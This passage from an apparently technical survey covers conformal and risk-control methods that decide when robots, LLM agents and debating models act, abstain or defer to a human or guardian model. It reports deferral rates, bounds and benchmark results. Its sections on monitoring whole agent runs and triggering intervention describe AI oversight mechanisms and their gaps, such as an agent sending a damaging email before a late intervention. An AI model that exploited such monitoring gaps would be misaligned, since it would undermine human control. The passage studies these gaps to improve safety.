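| Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 72% | 100% |
| No help | 41% | 38% | 0% | 0% |

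KnowNo met its target for plans, although the standard error over 50 runs was about 6 percentage points. It also asked fewer questions than Simple Set, which the researchers had tuned to the same planning error rate. But even though the target allowed one run in four to fail, the robot still asked for help in 92% of runs with only three objects.

The guarantee assumes that the person always answers correctly. If each sorting run involves three decisions, the robot asks about 1.7 questions per run, so a person who gets 10% of them wrong could spoil up to 17% of runs. The guarantee also assumes that the text given to the model describes the objects correctly and that the robot can carry out its plan. In an office kitchen test with a target of 85%, the plan was right 87% of the time, but the robot completed only 76% of the tasks.

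The maximum number of steps also has to be fixed in advance. The guarantee still holds if a run stops early, because removing steps can't reduce the run's lowest score, but it doesn't cover steps past the calibrated length.

The guarantee still holds with a worse language model, but the robot needs help more often. GPT-3.5 favoured options D and E regardless of their content. It still reached the target in the kitchen tasks, but it needed help in 86% of cases, compared with 67% for the original model, PaLM-2L.

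### Later robots

Several later systems kept KnowNo's approach and tried to ask fewer or more useful questions. *Introspective Planning* (2024) has the model explain which options fit the request before calibration. The paper gives one example of KnowNo acting when it should have asked and another of it asking unnecessarily. *CoFineLLM* (2025) fine-tunes the language model to produce smaller sets of options, which lowers the rate of help requests. *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction* (2024) builds a separate set for each robot in a team, so a user can see which robot needs help. Its guarantee covers the whole team's success but still assumes that the robots execute their skills correctly. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) applies the lowest-score method to a vision-language model that checks a robot's candidate actions.

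*Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues, 2026) changes the calibration. Its system, R2-VLA, controls a simulated robot arm and predicts how far each proposed action differs from what an expert would do. If the predicted difference exceeds a threshold, the expert takes over for that step. Because each intervention changes what happens next, raising the threshold doesn't always reduce the number of requests for the expert.

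They therefore test each candidate threshold on complete runs of every calibration task, resetting the task to its starting position each time and recording whether the robot succeeds. They then use a binomial test, with delta divided by the number of thresholds, to certify the thresholds with a low enough failure rate. The system uses the certified threshold with the fewest requests for help.

This removes two of KnowNo's assumptions, because clumsy movements and the expert's own mistakes now count as failures. But testing ten thresholds on 200 tasks takes 2,000 runs, and every task has to be resettable, which is easy in a simulator and much harder for an agent that sends real emails.

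R2-VLA met its target in 11 of 12 combinations of robot model and task collection, although the targets were only 35% to 80%. With the model π0-FAST, average success rose from 62.8% to 72.0% with expert help at 49% of steps. Asking equally often at random raised it to only 65.5%, so the timing of requests mattered. Long tasks needed the most help with all three models. On these tasks, π0-FAST succeeded in only 43% of runs with help at 66% of steps, up from 34% without help. The expert was another trained model, and its mistakes may partly explain the low success rate.

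### Failures hidden behind a good answer

An agent that searches documents and calls tools can fail without producing an obviously bad answer. It might retrieve an outdated price list and write a fluent reply based on it. ToolChain-CRC, which Opoku and Banahene published in June 2026, therefore scores the whole run. If the steps have risk scores S_1 to S_T, the run's score is

1 − (1 − S_1)(1 − S_2) … (1 − S_T).

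For example, steps with scores of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 give a run score of 0.32. The run score is always between the largest step score and the sum of the step scores. The system accepts runs that score below a threshold, which it calibrates on past runs with conformal risk control. Steps within a run can depend on each other in any way, but complete runs have to be exchangeable.

Opoku and Banahene prove that checking only final answers can miss failures. The share of runs that the system accepts despite a failure has two parts:

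accepted runs with a bad final answer + accepted runs with a good-looking answer but an earlier failure.

Suppose that out of 1,000 runs, the system accepts 30 with a bad answer and another 60 with an answer that looks fine but is based on the wrong document. Checking only the final answer gives a risk of 3%, but the risk for the whole run is 9%.

They conclude that the score has to take earlier steps into account, but strictly, only the *labels* have to. If the calibration labels count retrieving the wrong documents as a failure, conformal risk control is valid even with a score based on the final answer alone. Such a score would be worse at finding these failures, so the agent would have to defer more. The developer also has to decide whether a harmless bad retrieval should count as a failure. ToolChain-CRC counts it, even if the agent later found the right document.

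### The test results of ToolChain-CRC

The experiments used a risk budget of 8% and made retrieval harder partway through. Three of them used passages from SQuAD, a public question-answering dataset. "Risk" in the table is the share of all runs that the system accepted despite a failure.

| Test | Final answer only: risk | Final answer only: interventions | ToolChain-CRC: risk | ToolChain-CRC: interventions |
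|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval support | 31.7% | 45% | About 0% | 69% |
| Retrieve, answer and verify | 12.2% | 59% | 1.0% | 58% |
| Live loop with tools | 35.5% | 56% | 5.5% | 86% |

The middle row is the best evidence for scoring whole runs, because the risk fell by over 90% with no extra interventions. In the other two tests, some of the improvement came from intervening more.

In the live test, ToolChain-CRC accepted 13.6% of runs. Accepted failures made up 5.5% of all runs, so about 40% of the runs it accepted had failed. The system stayed within its limit on overall risk, but a user who received one of its answers would have had little reason to trust it. The test was extremely hard because retrieval failed in 91% of tasks.

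Scoring the whole run was also not enough by itself in that test. Without a correction for drift, its risk was 22.9%, higher than the 14.5% for a rule based on the prompt and retrieval. None of the experiments called a language model. The researchers scripted the agents and built in the hidden failures, so the results don't show how common such failures are in real agents.

When ToolChain-CRC uses similarity weights, its guarantee under drift also assumes that the failure rate changes by at most a constant L times the distance between the past and current runs. Opoku and Banahene estimate L and the distance from data. In their audit, the median resulting safety margin was 67.5 percentage points, too large for the theorem to be of practical use with an 8% budget. The measured risk was 0.3%, but the system intervened in 97.7% of runs. They sensibly present the margin as a warning sign.

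An early alarm can stop a run before the final answer. It uses the same betting argument as the anytime-valid methods and goes off when the evidence reaches 1/delta. This keeps the probability of a false alarm to at most delta, but it doesn't limit missed failures. With an 8% budget, one failed step can multiply the evidence by at most 1/0.08, or 12.5. A delta of 5% requires a factor of 20, so one failure alone can never set off the alarm. The alarm can therefore help when a run gradually goes wrong, but not when a single mistake is irreversible.

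The risk formula has a similar gap because it counts a stopped run as zero loss, even if the agent sent a damaging email at step 3 and the system intervened only at step 7. KnowNo avoids this by deciding before each action whether to ask for help.

### Deciding when several agents have talked enough

Systems in which several language models debate a question must choose when to stop as well as whether to act. In *From Debate to Decision*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) had three models discuss multiple-choice questions over four rounds. They averaged the models' probabilities and calibrated the combined output with conformal prediction. The system acts if only one answer remains in the prediction set and otherwise hands the question to a human.

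Agreement between the models was a poor safety signal. They unanimously chose a wrong answer on 586 of 4,158 questions. At a 5% error level, the conformal method's calibrated sets flagged 81.9% of these for review, along with 31.9% of the questions on which the models had correctly agreed. A simple threshold on the top probability flagged 79.4% and 26.8%, so the conformal method's main advantage was its guarantee. In mathematics, where the models were usually confident, the conformal method flagged only 11.4% of the wrong agreements.

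The guarantee applies to a round chosen in advance, but not to the more natural rule of stopping at the first round with only one answer left. With a 5% error rate per round, the right answer could be missing from at least one of the four sets up to 20% of the time. KnowNo's method should solve this by calibrating on the right answer's lowest score across all four rounds, which would cover every round at once but make the sets larger.

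*Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds*, by Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), gives a guarantee that covers a flexible stopping time. After each round, the system finds past debates in a similar state and computes a lower bound on how often their leading answer was right. It acts once the bound is high enough. The budget for wrong actions has three parts: the chance that the calibration fails, the remaining risk when the bound holds, and an allowance for information lost by summarising the debate in two numbers. The guarantee assumes that similar debates have similar success rates, which the researchers can test only indirectly.

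The system acted on 71% of questions from MMLU-Pro, a collection of professional exam questions, and 93.9% of those answers were right. Its budget allowed wrong actions on 38% of questions, but the models' final answers were wrong on only about 16%, so acting on every answer would also have met the budget. The same was true of all six benchmarks. The minimum possible budget was about 13%, because the statistical margin would have been 7.6 percentage points even if all 512 of the most similar past debates had been right, and another 5 points were reserved for the other two parts. A simple confidence threshold tuned to act on the same share of questions was about as accurate.

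Debates are also an easier case than tool use, because another round of discussion doesn't change anything outside the system. The researchers could record all four rounds for every question and work out afterwards what any stopping rule would have done. *Think Short, Defer Smart, Act, and Repeat* (2026) jointly calibrates when a model in an agent's loop stops reasoning and when it defers.

### The price of a guarantee for whole runs

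Calibrating on runs leaves far fewer independent cases than calibrating on steps. For example, 10,000 labelled steps might come from only 100 runs. If none of those runs failed, they would support a guarantee, with 95% confidence (delta = 5%), that at most 3% of runs fail. Treating the 10,000 steps as independent would appear to support a limit of 0.03% per step. But over 100 steps that adds up to the same 3%, so a developer who wants a guarantee for whole runs loses less by calibrating on runs than the drop in the number of cases suggests.

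Labelling whole runs may be easier, since someone can often check whether a task succeeded without judging every step. KnowNo needs a label for each step, and labelling 400 cases took about 4 hours for multi-step runs, compared with 1.5 hours for single decisions.

The extra deferral is harder to avoid, but it depends on how many steps can make a run fail. Suppose only five of 100 steps are irreversible and the agent reliably notices and repairs its other mistakes. If errors are independent, a 95% success rate requires an error rate of about 1% on each of those five steps, instead of 0.05% on each of the 100. Making more actions reversible could therefore help more than improving the score.

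Changes in tools also affect whole runs more than single steps. If each step has an independent 2% chance of using an updated tool, about 33% of 20-step runs will use it at least once. Runs from before the update no longer represent those runs.

An agent that learns from its work has this problem even if its tools stay the same. When R2-VLA adds the expert's corrections to its memory, the same situation can lead to a different action and a different risk score. Liu and colleagues therefore collect fresh calibration runs after every update and divide delta among the planned rounds so that the guarantee covers all of them. With ten rounds, a single candidate threshold, and the failure budget and overall delta both at 5%, each round needs at least 104 error-free runs instead of the 59 that a single round would need, for a total of at least 1,040.

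## How much deferral a risk cap forces on language models, 2024 to 2026

A risk guarantee does not limit how often an agent defers. Researchers have measured deferral rates mostly on language models that answer questions or write short programs, where deferring means declining the task. These tests are simpler than whole agent runs, but their tasks have known answers, so it is easy to count the correct outputs that a threshold rejects.

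In *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024) used conformal risk control to decide when Gemini Pro should decline to answer. They knew of no earlier work that used conformal methods for this purpose in language models. Their system takes the model's main answer, samples ten more, asks the model how many of the ten agree with the main one, and declines if too few do.

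One experiment capped the overall risk at 10% on a set of 4,000 puzzles about when a person could have visited a place. With 3,200 calibration puzzles, the model declined about 11% of the time. With the log-probability of the answer as the score instead, it declined about 23% of the time and still let through slightly more errors. That version had no finite-sample correction, but the correction is tiny with 3,200 cases. The log-probability of a text falls as it gets longer, so a long correct explanation can look less reliable than a short wrong one. On trivia questions with short answers, the two scores did about equally well.

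The type of guarantee mattered much less. High-probability bounds led to nearly the same deferral rates as the guarantee in expectation. The exception was the empirical Bernstein bound, which let through no errors with 300 or fewer calibration puzzles, presumably because it deferred nearly everything.

The error rates are less certain than the guarantee suggests because Gemini also judged whether each puzzle answer matched the reference answer. After checking 100 cases by hand, Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues estimated that Gemini's judgments could understate the true error rate by up to 5 percentage points, half the allowed error rate.

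### The minimum deferral rate

Some deferral is unavoidable if the model is wrong more often than the cap allows. Let mu be the base error rate, meaning the error rate if the model answered everything, and let D be the share of cases it defers. Each error is in either an accepted case or a deferred one. Under a cap of alpha on the selective risk, accepted errors make up at most alpha × (1 − D) of all cases. Deferred errors make up at most D, because a deferred case can contain at most one error. Therefore

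mu ≤ alpha × (1 − D) + D,

which rearranges to

D ≥ (mu − alpha) / (1 − alpha).

No calibration method or score can get below this minimum, however much data the developer has. If the cap applies to the overall risk, the minimum is mu − alpha.

In the four-band example, the base error rate is 6.6%, so a 5% cap on selective risk requires deferring at least 17 of the 1,000 actions (1.6/95, or 1.7%).

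Kotte recommends calculating this minimum before calibrating anything. In one test, a Qwen2.5 model with 72 billion parameters had an average loss of 24% when picking out names in news articles. With a 10% cap, it would have to defer at least 15.6% of the passages (0.14/0.90). A version with 3 billion parameters had an average loss of 42%, which raises the minimum to 35.6%. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, five models were wrong 80% of the time on average and would have to decline 78% of the questions.

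### What an imperfect score adds

An agent reaches the minimum only if every case it defers would have been wrong. In the four-band example with a 5% cap, the minimum is 17 actions, but the optimal rule defers 36 because they all come from band D, where only half the actions are wrong.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, derive a formula that includes this effect. Write G for the share of deferred cases that would have been wrong. If the system doesn't change any answers, their formula gives

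D = (mu − alpha) / (G − alpha)

for an agent that exactly meets the cap. With a base error rate of 24% and a 10% cap, the cost rises quickly as G falls.

| Deferred cases that would have been wrong (G) | Deferral rate needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | 16% |
| 85% | 19% |
| 59% | 29% |
| 31% | 67% |
| 24% (random deferral) | 100% |

Zhang, Wang and colleagues measured G for three open models on three sets of factual questions. G averaged 59% when the score was the log-probability of the answer, and rose to 85% with semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning varies between several sampled answers. A model trained to say when it doesn't know reached 84% at the same deferral rate, so the training did not make it better at choosing what to decline. These percentages don't carry over directly to other tasks, because G also depends on the base error rate and on how often the agent defers.

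Stricter caps lower G because a good rule defers the worst cases first. In the four-band example, a 2% cap requires deferring 250 actions, only 51 of which would have been wrong. With a perfect score, 47 deferrals would be enough.

### Kotte's 716 configurations

Kotte's study covers six open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and eight datasets. The tasks were picking out names, extracting data as JSON, and answering factual and multiple-choice questions. Each of the 716 configurations combines a model, a dataset, one of six scores and a cap on selective risk between 5% and 20%. Kotte calibrated on 60% of each dataset with delta set to 10%, and compared three high-probability bounds: Hoeffding's inequality, empirical Bernstein (which also uses the variance of the losses) and a bound based on betting.

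| | Hoeffding | Empirical Bernstein | Betting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified, all 716 configurations | 51 | 72 | 80 |
| Certified, 88 with low variance | 47 | 65 | 72 |
| Certified, the other 628 | 4 | 7 | 8 |
| Average deferral where all three certified | 7.6% | 6.9% | 6.2% |

No certified threshold exceeded its cap on the test data. The betting bound certified over 50% more configurations than Hoeffding's inequality, but 25 of the 29 extra certificates were in the low-variance group. Judging by the averages for each dataset, this group is mainly JSON extraction, where the average loss was 3.3% and most caps required no deferral. On the harder tasks, the best bound certified about 1% of configurations.

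The ranking of the bounds also changed with looser caps. At a 30% cap, Hoeffding's inequality certified 42 of 179 configurations, the betting bound 41 and empirical Bernstein 35. Empirical Bernstein adds a term that is large when the agent accepts few cases, which cancels out its advantage when the losses vary a lot.

Kotte concludes that the difficulty depends on the base error rate relative to the cap, "not the bound or score". That seems too strong. Under a 10% cap, the 72-billion-parameter model had to defer at least 15.6% of passages, which would still leave 84% to accept. But Kotte reports a certificate for this model on that task only at a cap of 25%, which is above its base error rate. This is partly because many outputs were only partly wrong, so deferring one removes less than a full error, but the scores were probably a bigger obstacle.

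A common measure of a score is its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a safer score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect score gives 1. Kotte ran only two scores on the largest model, both based on token probabilities. Their AUROC on this dataset averaged about 0.54 across the models. The strongest general score was self-consistency, the share of ten sampled answers that match the main one. Its AUROC on TriviaQA was 0.82, compared with 0.62 for the better token-based score.

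Kotte also combined the scores and gained no new certificates, but the combination raised the AUROC by only 0.004 on average, so this is a weak test of what a much better score could do. The base error rate matters too. On Natural Questions, self-consistency had an AUROC of 0.81, but no configuration could meet even a 20% cap, since 80% of the answers were wrong.

### The same cap with different scores

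A clearer test keeps the calibration method and the cap fixed and changes only the score. *Task Abstention for Large Language Models in Code Generation* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this for programming tasks. For each task, the system generates 64 programs and 64 test inputs, runs the programs, and groups those that behave identically. It refuses the task if the largest group is too small. A filter removes test inputs that cause widespread crashes or many different outputs, because such inputs are often invalid.

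They compared this score with perplexity, which is higher when the model assigns its own text a lower probability. They applied *Learn then Test* to both, with a 20% cap and delta set to 10%. On MBPP, a collection of nearly 1,000 Python problems, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B had to refuse about 30% of tasks with the behaviour-based score and over 80% with perplexity. In a separate test, generating four times as many samples for the perplexity score did not close the gap.

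It is unclear which risk these percentages refer to. In the printed formula, a refused task counts as zero risk, so the cap would apply to the risk across all tasks, including refused ones. But accepting fewer than 20% of tasks keeps that risk below 20% even if every accepted task fails. The need to refuse over 80% makes more sense if Zhou and colleagues measured the risk among accepted tasks only. The comparison between scores is still informative, though running 64 programs on 64 inputs takes far more computation than reading off a probability.

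A good score doesn't always need many samples. Chen and Li, whose model solves mathematics problems within a fixed length of output, score a single attempt by averaging the negative log-probability of the least likely tenth of the tokens in the explanation and answer. On Omni-MATH, this score had an AUROC of 0.76 for the main model, compared with 0.63 for a score that used only the final answer. Summing the negative log-probability over the whole text was much worse. In one setting its AUROC was 0.11, so it usually ranked wrong answers as safer than right ones, because the right ones tended to be longer.

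Even with the better score, about a third of the answers withheld under the 6.5% cap on overall risk were right. The cap cut wrong submissions from 30% of the problems to about 6%, and right ones from 29% to about 17%.

A cap on the selective risk would have cost more. About half of the submitted answers were wrong before calibration, so a 10% cap would require withholding at least 45% of them. Chen and Li tried to certify the selective risk in 72 settings on Omni-MATH and succeeded in three, all with a 30% cap. On an easier set of problems they succeeded in 49 of 72. A smaller model also happened to meet the 6.5% cap on overall risk there without withholding anything, because it submitted wrong answers to only 5% of the problems. (It often ran out of space before it could answer at all.)

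A score can also measure the wrong thing. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) distinguishes questions that have no answer from questions that the model would get wrong. A score designed to detect unanswerable questions could not be used to certify a wrong-answer limit below 31% for any of the tested models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. The scores of right and wrong answers largely overlapped, so moving the threshold didn't separate them.

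### Small models and small calibration sets

*Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, 2026) tests one of the easiest scores to obtain, a confidence between 0 and 100 that the model states with its answer. The study covered 11 open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on school science questions (ARC-Challenge) and on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. Shen used 200 calibration questions per dataset and an exact binomial bound with delta at 5%.

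With a 20% cap on the selective risk, 3 of the 22 combinations of model and dataset received a certificate.

| Model and questions | Base error rate | Accepted | Errors among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, science | 8.2% | 99.8% | 8.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, science | 12.1% | 93.3% | 10.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, TruthfulQA | 21.5% | 43.6% | 14.2% |

The first two models would have met the cap without deferring any questions. The third had to defer over half of them, although the minimum deferral rate for its base error rate of 21.5% was about 2%. Its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.63, one of the better results in the study. The median stated confidence was between 80% and 100% for every model on both datasets, even for models that were usually wrong.

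Correcting this overconfidence doesn't reduce the deferral rate. Shen proves that any strictly increasing adjustment of the confidences keeps the answers in the same order, so it doesn't change the possible trade-offs between risk and acceptance. For one small Gemma model on the science questions, such an adjustment cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 69 percentage points to 3, but the AUROC was still 0.52, meaning the confidences barely distinguished correct answers from wrong ones.

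These results also depended heavily on sample size. None of the 22 combinations met a 10% cap, even though Qwen2.5-14B was wrong on only 8.2% of the science questions. With 200 calibration questions and a single threshold, the binomial bound allows at most 12 errors, or 6%, and testing several thresholds lowers that number. Gemma 3 12B received no certificate at 20% despite a base error rate of 10.8%. More calibration data would probably have helped these two models, while a better score might not have.

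Kotte found a similar effect when only 10% of each dataset was available for calibration. The betting bound certified 4.2% of configurations and Hoeffding's inequality 1.1%, a much larger ratio than with the full calibration set, so the choice of bound deserves some attention when labels are scarce. With enough labels, the evidence from code, mathematics and Gemini's puzzles suggests that a developer gains more from improving the score than from changing the bound.

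A bound that looks unusually efficient may also be missing a correction. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) proves its guarantee for thresholds fixed in advance, with delta divided among them. The printed algorithm instead tries every calibration score as a threshold, uses the full delta each time, and keeps the loosest one that passes. This favours thresholds that pass by chance, so it could reduce deferral by weakening the guarantee. The procedure sensibly reports that a cap is unattainable if no threshold passes.

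### Results on stronger models

Most of these tests used open models with fewer than 100 billion parameters, so their base error rates don't describe frontier models. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* tests 11 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude 5 Sonnet, but its main method has no statistical guarantee. The model lists the information it needs, rates its confidence in each item, and answers only if its average confidence is at least 0.9. That threshold is not calibrated to any risk cap.

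The models declined an average of 12.3% of TruthfulQA's 817 questions. Their error rate was 13.1% when they had to answer everything and 10.3% on the questions they answered when they could decline. They could have achieved the same improvement by declining about 3% of questions, if they had declined only ones they would have got wrong. The ordinary model got 31.3% of the declined questions wrong, 2.4 times its overall error rate.

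| Model | Error rate, answering everything | Declined | Errors among accepted | Minimum for the same result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 10.5% | 8.1% | 9.5% | 1.1% |
| Claude 5 Sonnet | 10.8% | 8.2% | 9.5% | 1.4% |

These figures are weak evidence about stronger models, because strong and weak models score almost the same on the test. When asked directly, eight of the 11 models scored between 89.0% and 89.2%, including GPT-5.5 and a Mistral model with only 7 billion parameters. Gemma 3 12B also scored 89%, but in Shen's study it scored 67% on 617 of the same questions. Something other than the models' knowledge probably limits the scores, such as mistakes in the answer key or a problem with the test. Scores also varied little on a second test of 300 factual questions, where the accuracy of five models, from Llama 3 8B to GPT-5.5, had a standard deviation of about 1 percentage point.

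A lower base error rate reduces the minimum deferral rate. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained models only to answer more accurately, then applied a threshold. At the same deferral rate, the trained models had lower selective risk than the untrained models in 81 of 90 comparisons.

But a better model can still need to defer often if its owner also wants a stricter cap. Suppose a model is wrong in 2% of cases and the cap is 1%. If it deferred only cases it would get wrong, it could meet the cap by deferring about 1% of all cases. But if the deferred cases are wrong 2.4 times as often as average, as in the self-questioning test, fewer than 5% of them would have been errors, and the model would have to defer about 26% of all cases to meet the cap.

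## Choosing a point between safety and usefulness, 1970 to 2026

A developer who learns that a 1% risk cap would make the agent defer a quarter of its cases may decide that 2% is good enough. To compare thresholds, developers usually use the risk–coverage curve, which plots selective risk against acceptance rate for every possible threshold. It descends from the error–reject curve that Chow described in 1970.

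### The risk–coverage curve and its area

In the four-band example, the curve stays at 1.0% until the acceptance rate reaches 60%, where the agent accepts all of band A. It then rises to 2.5% at an acceptance rate of 85%, 4.3% at 95% and 6.6% at 100%.

Researchers often reduce the curve to a single number, the area under it (AURC), which is lower for better systems. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) gives the formula for N cases. Sort them from the safest score to the riskiest, and let R_i be the error rate among the first i. Then

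AURC = (R_1 + R_2 + … + R_N) / N.

*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* explains that this is the average selective risk for a user who picks the acceptance rate at random. It is about 1.7% in the four-band example.

The area under the curve averages results over all acceptance rates, but people choose a particular rate. If two scores rank the same 1,000 actions differently, the one with the better area can do worse at the threshold in use.

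| Actions accepted | Wrong, first score | Wrong, second score |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 6 (1.0%) | 0 (0.0%) |
| 850 | 21 (2.5%) | 27 (3.2%) |
| 950 | 41 (4.3%) | 42 (4.4%) |
| 1,000 | 66 (6.6%) | 66 (6.6%) |
| Area under the curve | 1.7% | 1.1% |

The second score has an area about a third smaller, but it is better only if the agent accepts fewer than 725 actions. An owner who wants the agent to handle 850 actions would get 27 errors with the second score instead of 21.

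The second score does better on area because the area weights confident mistakes very heavily. An error on the safest-looking action raises the error rate at every point of the curve. With 1,000 actions, that error adds about 11 times as much to the area as an error in the middle of the ranking.

Traub and colleagues think this weight is too large. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, they found a system that was more accurate than a rival and ranked its answers better, but had a worse AURC because of a few confident mistakes on ambiguous or mislabelled pictures. They propose using the area under the *overall* risk instead, where an error on the safest-looking case counts only twice as much as one in the middle. Switching to this measure changed the top three of 13 scores on five of six datasets.

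Their measure is better for comparing methods in general, but it doesn't help the owner in the example. The measure is 1.1% for the first score and 0.95% for the second, so it also favours the score that does worse at 850 actions.

Few decisions may be usable even after a large improvement in area. In *CorrectGuard*, Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) trained models to predict whether a security filter's decisions were right. Their best rankings roughly halved the area for three filters, from 0.33–0.44 to 0.17–0.22. But at an observed error rate of 15%, the filters could keep only 37.5% to 52.0% of their decisions.

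Comparing systems near the point where someone will use them is more informative. Zhang, Wang and colleagues compare error rates at the same acceptance rate, partly because a model trained to abstain has only one operating point and so has no curve. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) reports how far the actual selective risk is from the target at each of several caps, and also reports a version of the area under the curve.

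### Dominated points and the Pareto front

The acceptance rate is a crude measure of an agent's usefulness, because deferring a step can prevent the agent from completing its task or make no difference if the agent finds another way. Developers therefore often plot the failure rate against task success or reward. One operating point *dominates* another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on one. The points that no other point dominates form the *Pareto front*, and an owner only needs to consider those.

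In the text-game test in Overman and Bayati's *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, the agent with a 15% target committed fewer violations and earned a slightly higher reward than it did without oversight. The 15% target therefore dominates no oversight, although the difference in reward is within the noise. On Feng and colleagues' phone benchmark, neither GPT-5 alone nor the controlled agent dominates, because GPT-5 did less harm but completed far fewer tasks.

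An owner can also switch between two settings at random. In the game test, the 5% target led to a violation rate of 6.2% and a reward of 39.5. Using the 10% target in 57% of runs and the cautious baseline in the rest would give the same violation rate and an average reward of 43.0. The difference in reward is again within the noise, but random mixing is a useful benchmark because it needs no score.

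### Four ways to pick a point

A designer can set a penalty for each deferral and add deferrals until the next one would remove too few errors to justify the penalty. The alternative is to fix a maximum risk and choose the loosest threshold that stays within it.

A limit on reviewers' time works the other way round. If a check takes two minutes and the reviewer has five hours a day, they can check 150 actions, which is exactly the number that fall in bands C and D on average. But if the day's 1,000 actions are independent draws, the number deferred varies with a standard deviation of about 11, so the reviewer would run out of time on almost half of all days. The owner would need time for about 169 checks to reduce this to one day in twenty.

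The owner can also set a risk budget first and then choose the threshold within it that has the lowest total loss from errors and deferrals. With a 5% cap on selective risk and a deferral counted as a tenth of an error, the agent accepts A and B, as before. A 2% cap would allow it to accept only A or nothing, and would raise the total loss from the equivalent of 36 errors per 1,000 actions to 46. This approach seems best when the owner can roughly estimate how bad a deferral is relative to an error.

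*CAP* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) trains a policy to choose a risk level for each input, rather than using a single point for all inputs. It guarantees that the policy's measured coverage reliably estimates its true coverage.

### Choosing after seeing the curve

Most owners want to see the curve before they choose a threshold. But a guarantee for a threshold fixed in advance doesn't cover one they picked using the same data, because a threshold that looks good by luck also has a risk bound that is too low.

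Nguyen, Pathak and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Adaptive Tradeoffs among Multiple Risks in Distribution-Free Prediction*, tested a system that lists the objects in a photograph. They chose the threshold that minimised the sum of the missed-object and false-detection rates on the calibration data. Then they computed a bound on the missed-object rate as if they had fixed the threshold beforehand. The bound should have failed at most 10% of the time, but it failed 14% of the time with 300 or 500 calibration photographs.

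The owner can fix this by computing bounds that hold for all the candidate thresholds at once. With four candidates and delta at 5%, the owner can use a quarter of delta, or 1.25%, for each candidate's exact binomial bound. This table shows the resulting bounds on overall risk in the four-band example, with 1,000 calibration cases.

| Bands accepted | Observed risk | Bound if fixed in advance | Bound valid for all four |
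|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6% | 1.2% | 1.4% |
| A, B | 2.1% | 3.0% | 3.4% |
| A, B, C | 4.1% | 5.3% | 5.7% |
| A, B, C, D | 6.6% | 8.0% | 8.6% |

With 95% confidence, every number in the last column is a valid limit. The owner can therefore study the table, change their mind and still rely on the bound for whichever row they pick. Allowing this choice loosens the bounds by at most 0.6 percentage points.

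It costs more if the owner wants to choose from *every* possible threshold. Nguyen and colleagues prove that for losses between 0 and 1 that never rise as the threshold gets stricter, the true risk is at most the observed risk plus

√(log(e/delta) / 2n)

at all thresholds simultaneously, where e is about 2.718. That is 4.5 percentage points for 1,000 cases, or 3.9 points with a sharper constant that applies when each loss is 0 or 1. Under a 5% cap on overall risk, the owner could then accept only band A. Nguyen and colleagues also offer a tighter version based on resampling, but its guarantee is only approximate for finite samples. A short list of thresholds, written down in advance, is usually the better choice.

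Changing the budget causes the same problem as changing the threshold. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) describes a scientist who tests 100 hypotheses with a 5% limit on false discoveries, gets only two discoveries, and relaxes the limit to 10%. Relaxing the limit after seeing the results voids the guarantee, and an owner would void it too by loosening a cap because the agent defers too much. Simultaneous bounds avoid the problem because they don't depend on the budget. *Beyond Fixed False Discovery Rates* (2026) also allows the error level to depend on the data. It uses e-variables, which measure evidence much as the gambler's balance does in the betting argument.

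Uddin and Bauer (2026), in *Conformal LLM Routing with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, compared thresholds with and without a statistical margin. Their system sends each question to either a cheap language model or an expensive one. A failure is a question that the cheap model gets wrong and the expensive one would have got right. On school mathematics, with a 30% cap on failures among the questions sent to the cheap model, they found:

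| Threshold | Sent to the cheap model | Failures among them |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned on a validation set | 59.6% | 31.7% |
| With a binomial margin | 36.7% | 28.0% |

The difference in usefulness is large, but the evidence on safety is weak. The tuned threshold exceeded the cap by about one standard error on a single test set. The other threshold also lacks the correction for selection, because the procedure tests all the calibration scores, each at the full delta, and picks the loosest one that passes.

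Their score was poor overall, with an AUROC of 0.578, below the 0.608 that would have ensured a workable threshold under their assumptions. A workable threshold existed anyway because the score separated good from bad questions well enough at the safe end of the ranking. This is another reason not to judge a score by its average performance over all thresholds.

### Conformal Arbitrage

In the systems described so far, deferring usually means asking a person. *Conformal Arbitrage* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) calibrates when a primary model should hand over to a more cautious guardian, which can be another model or a human expert. The primary model might be cheaper or more helpful than the guardian.

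1. The primary model scores every possible answer.
2. The system shortlists each answer that scores within a margin lambda of the top one.
3. If only one answer is on the shortlist, the system uses it. Otherwise, the guardian picks from the shortlist.

A larger lambda makes the shortlists longer and the handovers more frequent. The loss is the difference between the guardian's score for the best answer overall and its score for the best answer on the shortlist. This loss never rises as lambda grows, so conformal risk control can find the smallest lambda that fits the budget. The guarantee applies to the expected loss as measured by the guardian's scores, so the guardian's own mistakes don't count against the budget.

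On TruthfulQA, GPT-4.1 nano was the primary model and the larger GPT-4.1 was the guardian. The budget limited how far accuracy could fall below the guardian's. The results are averages over 30 random splits, each with 400 calibration questions.

| Budget | Accuracy | Handed over | Cost per 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary model only | 55.9% | 0% | $0.03 |
| 25% | 62.1% | 28% | $0.19 |
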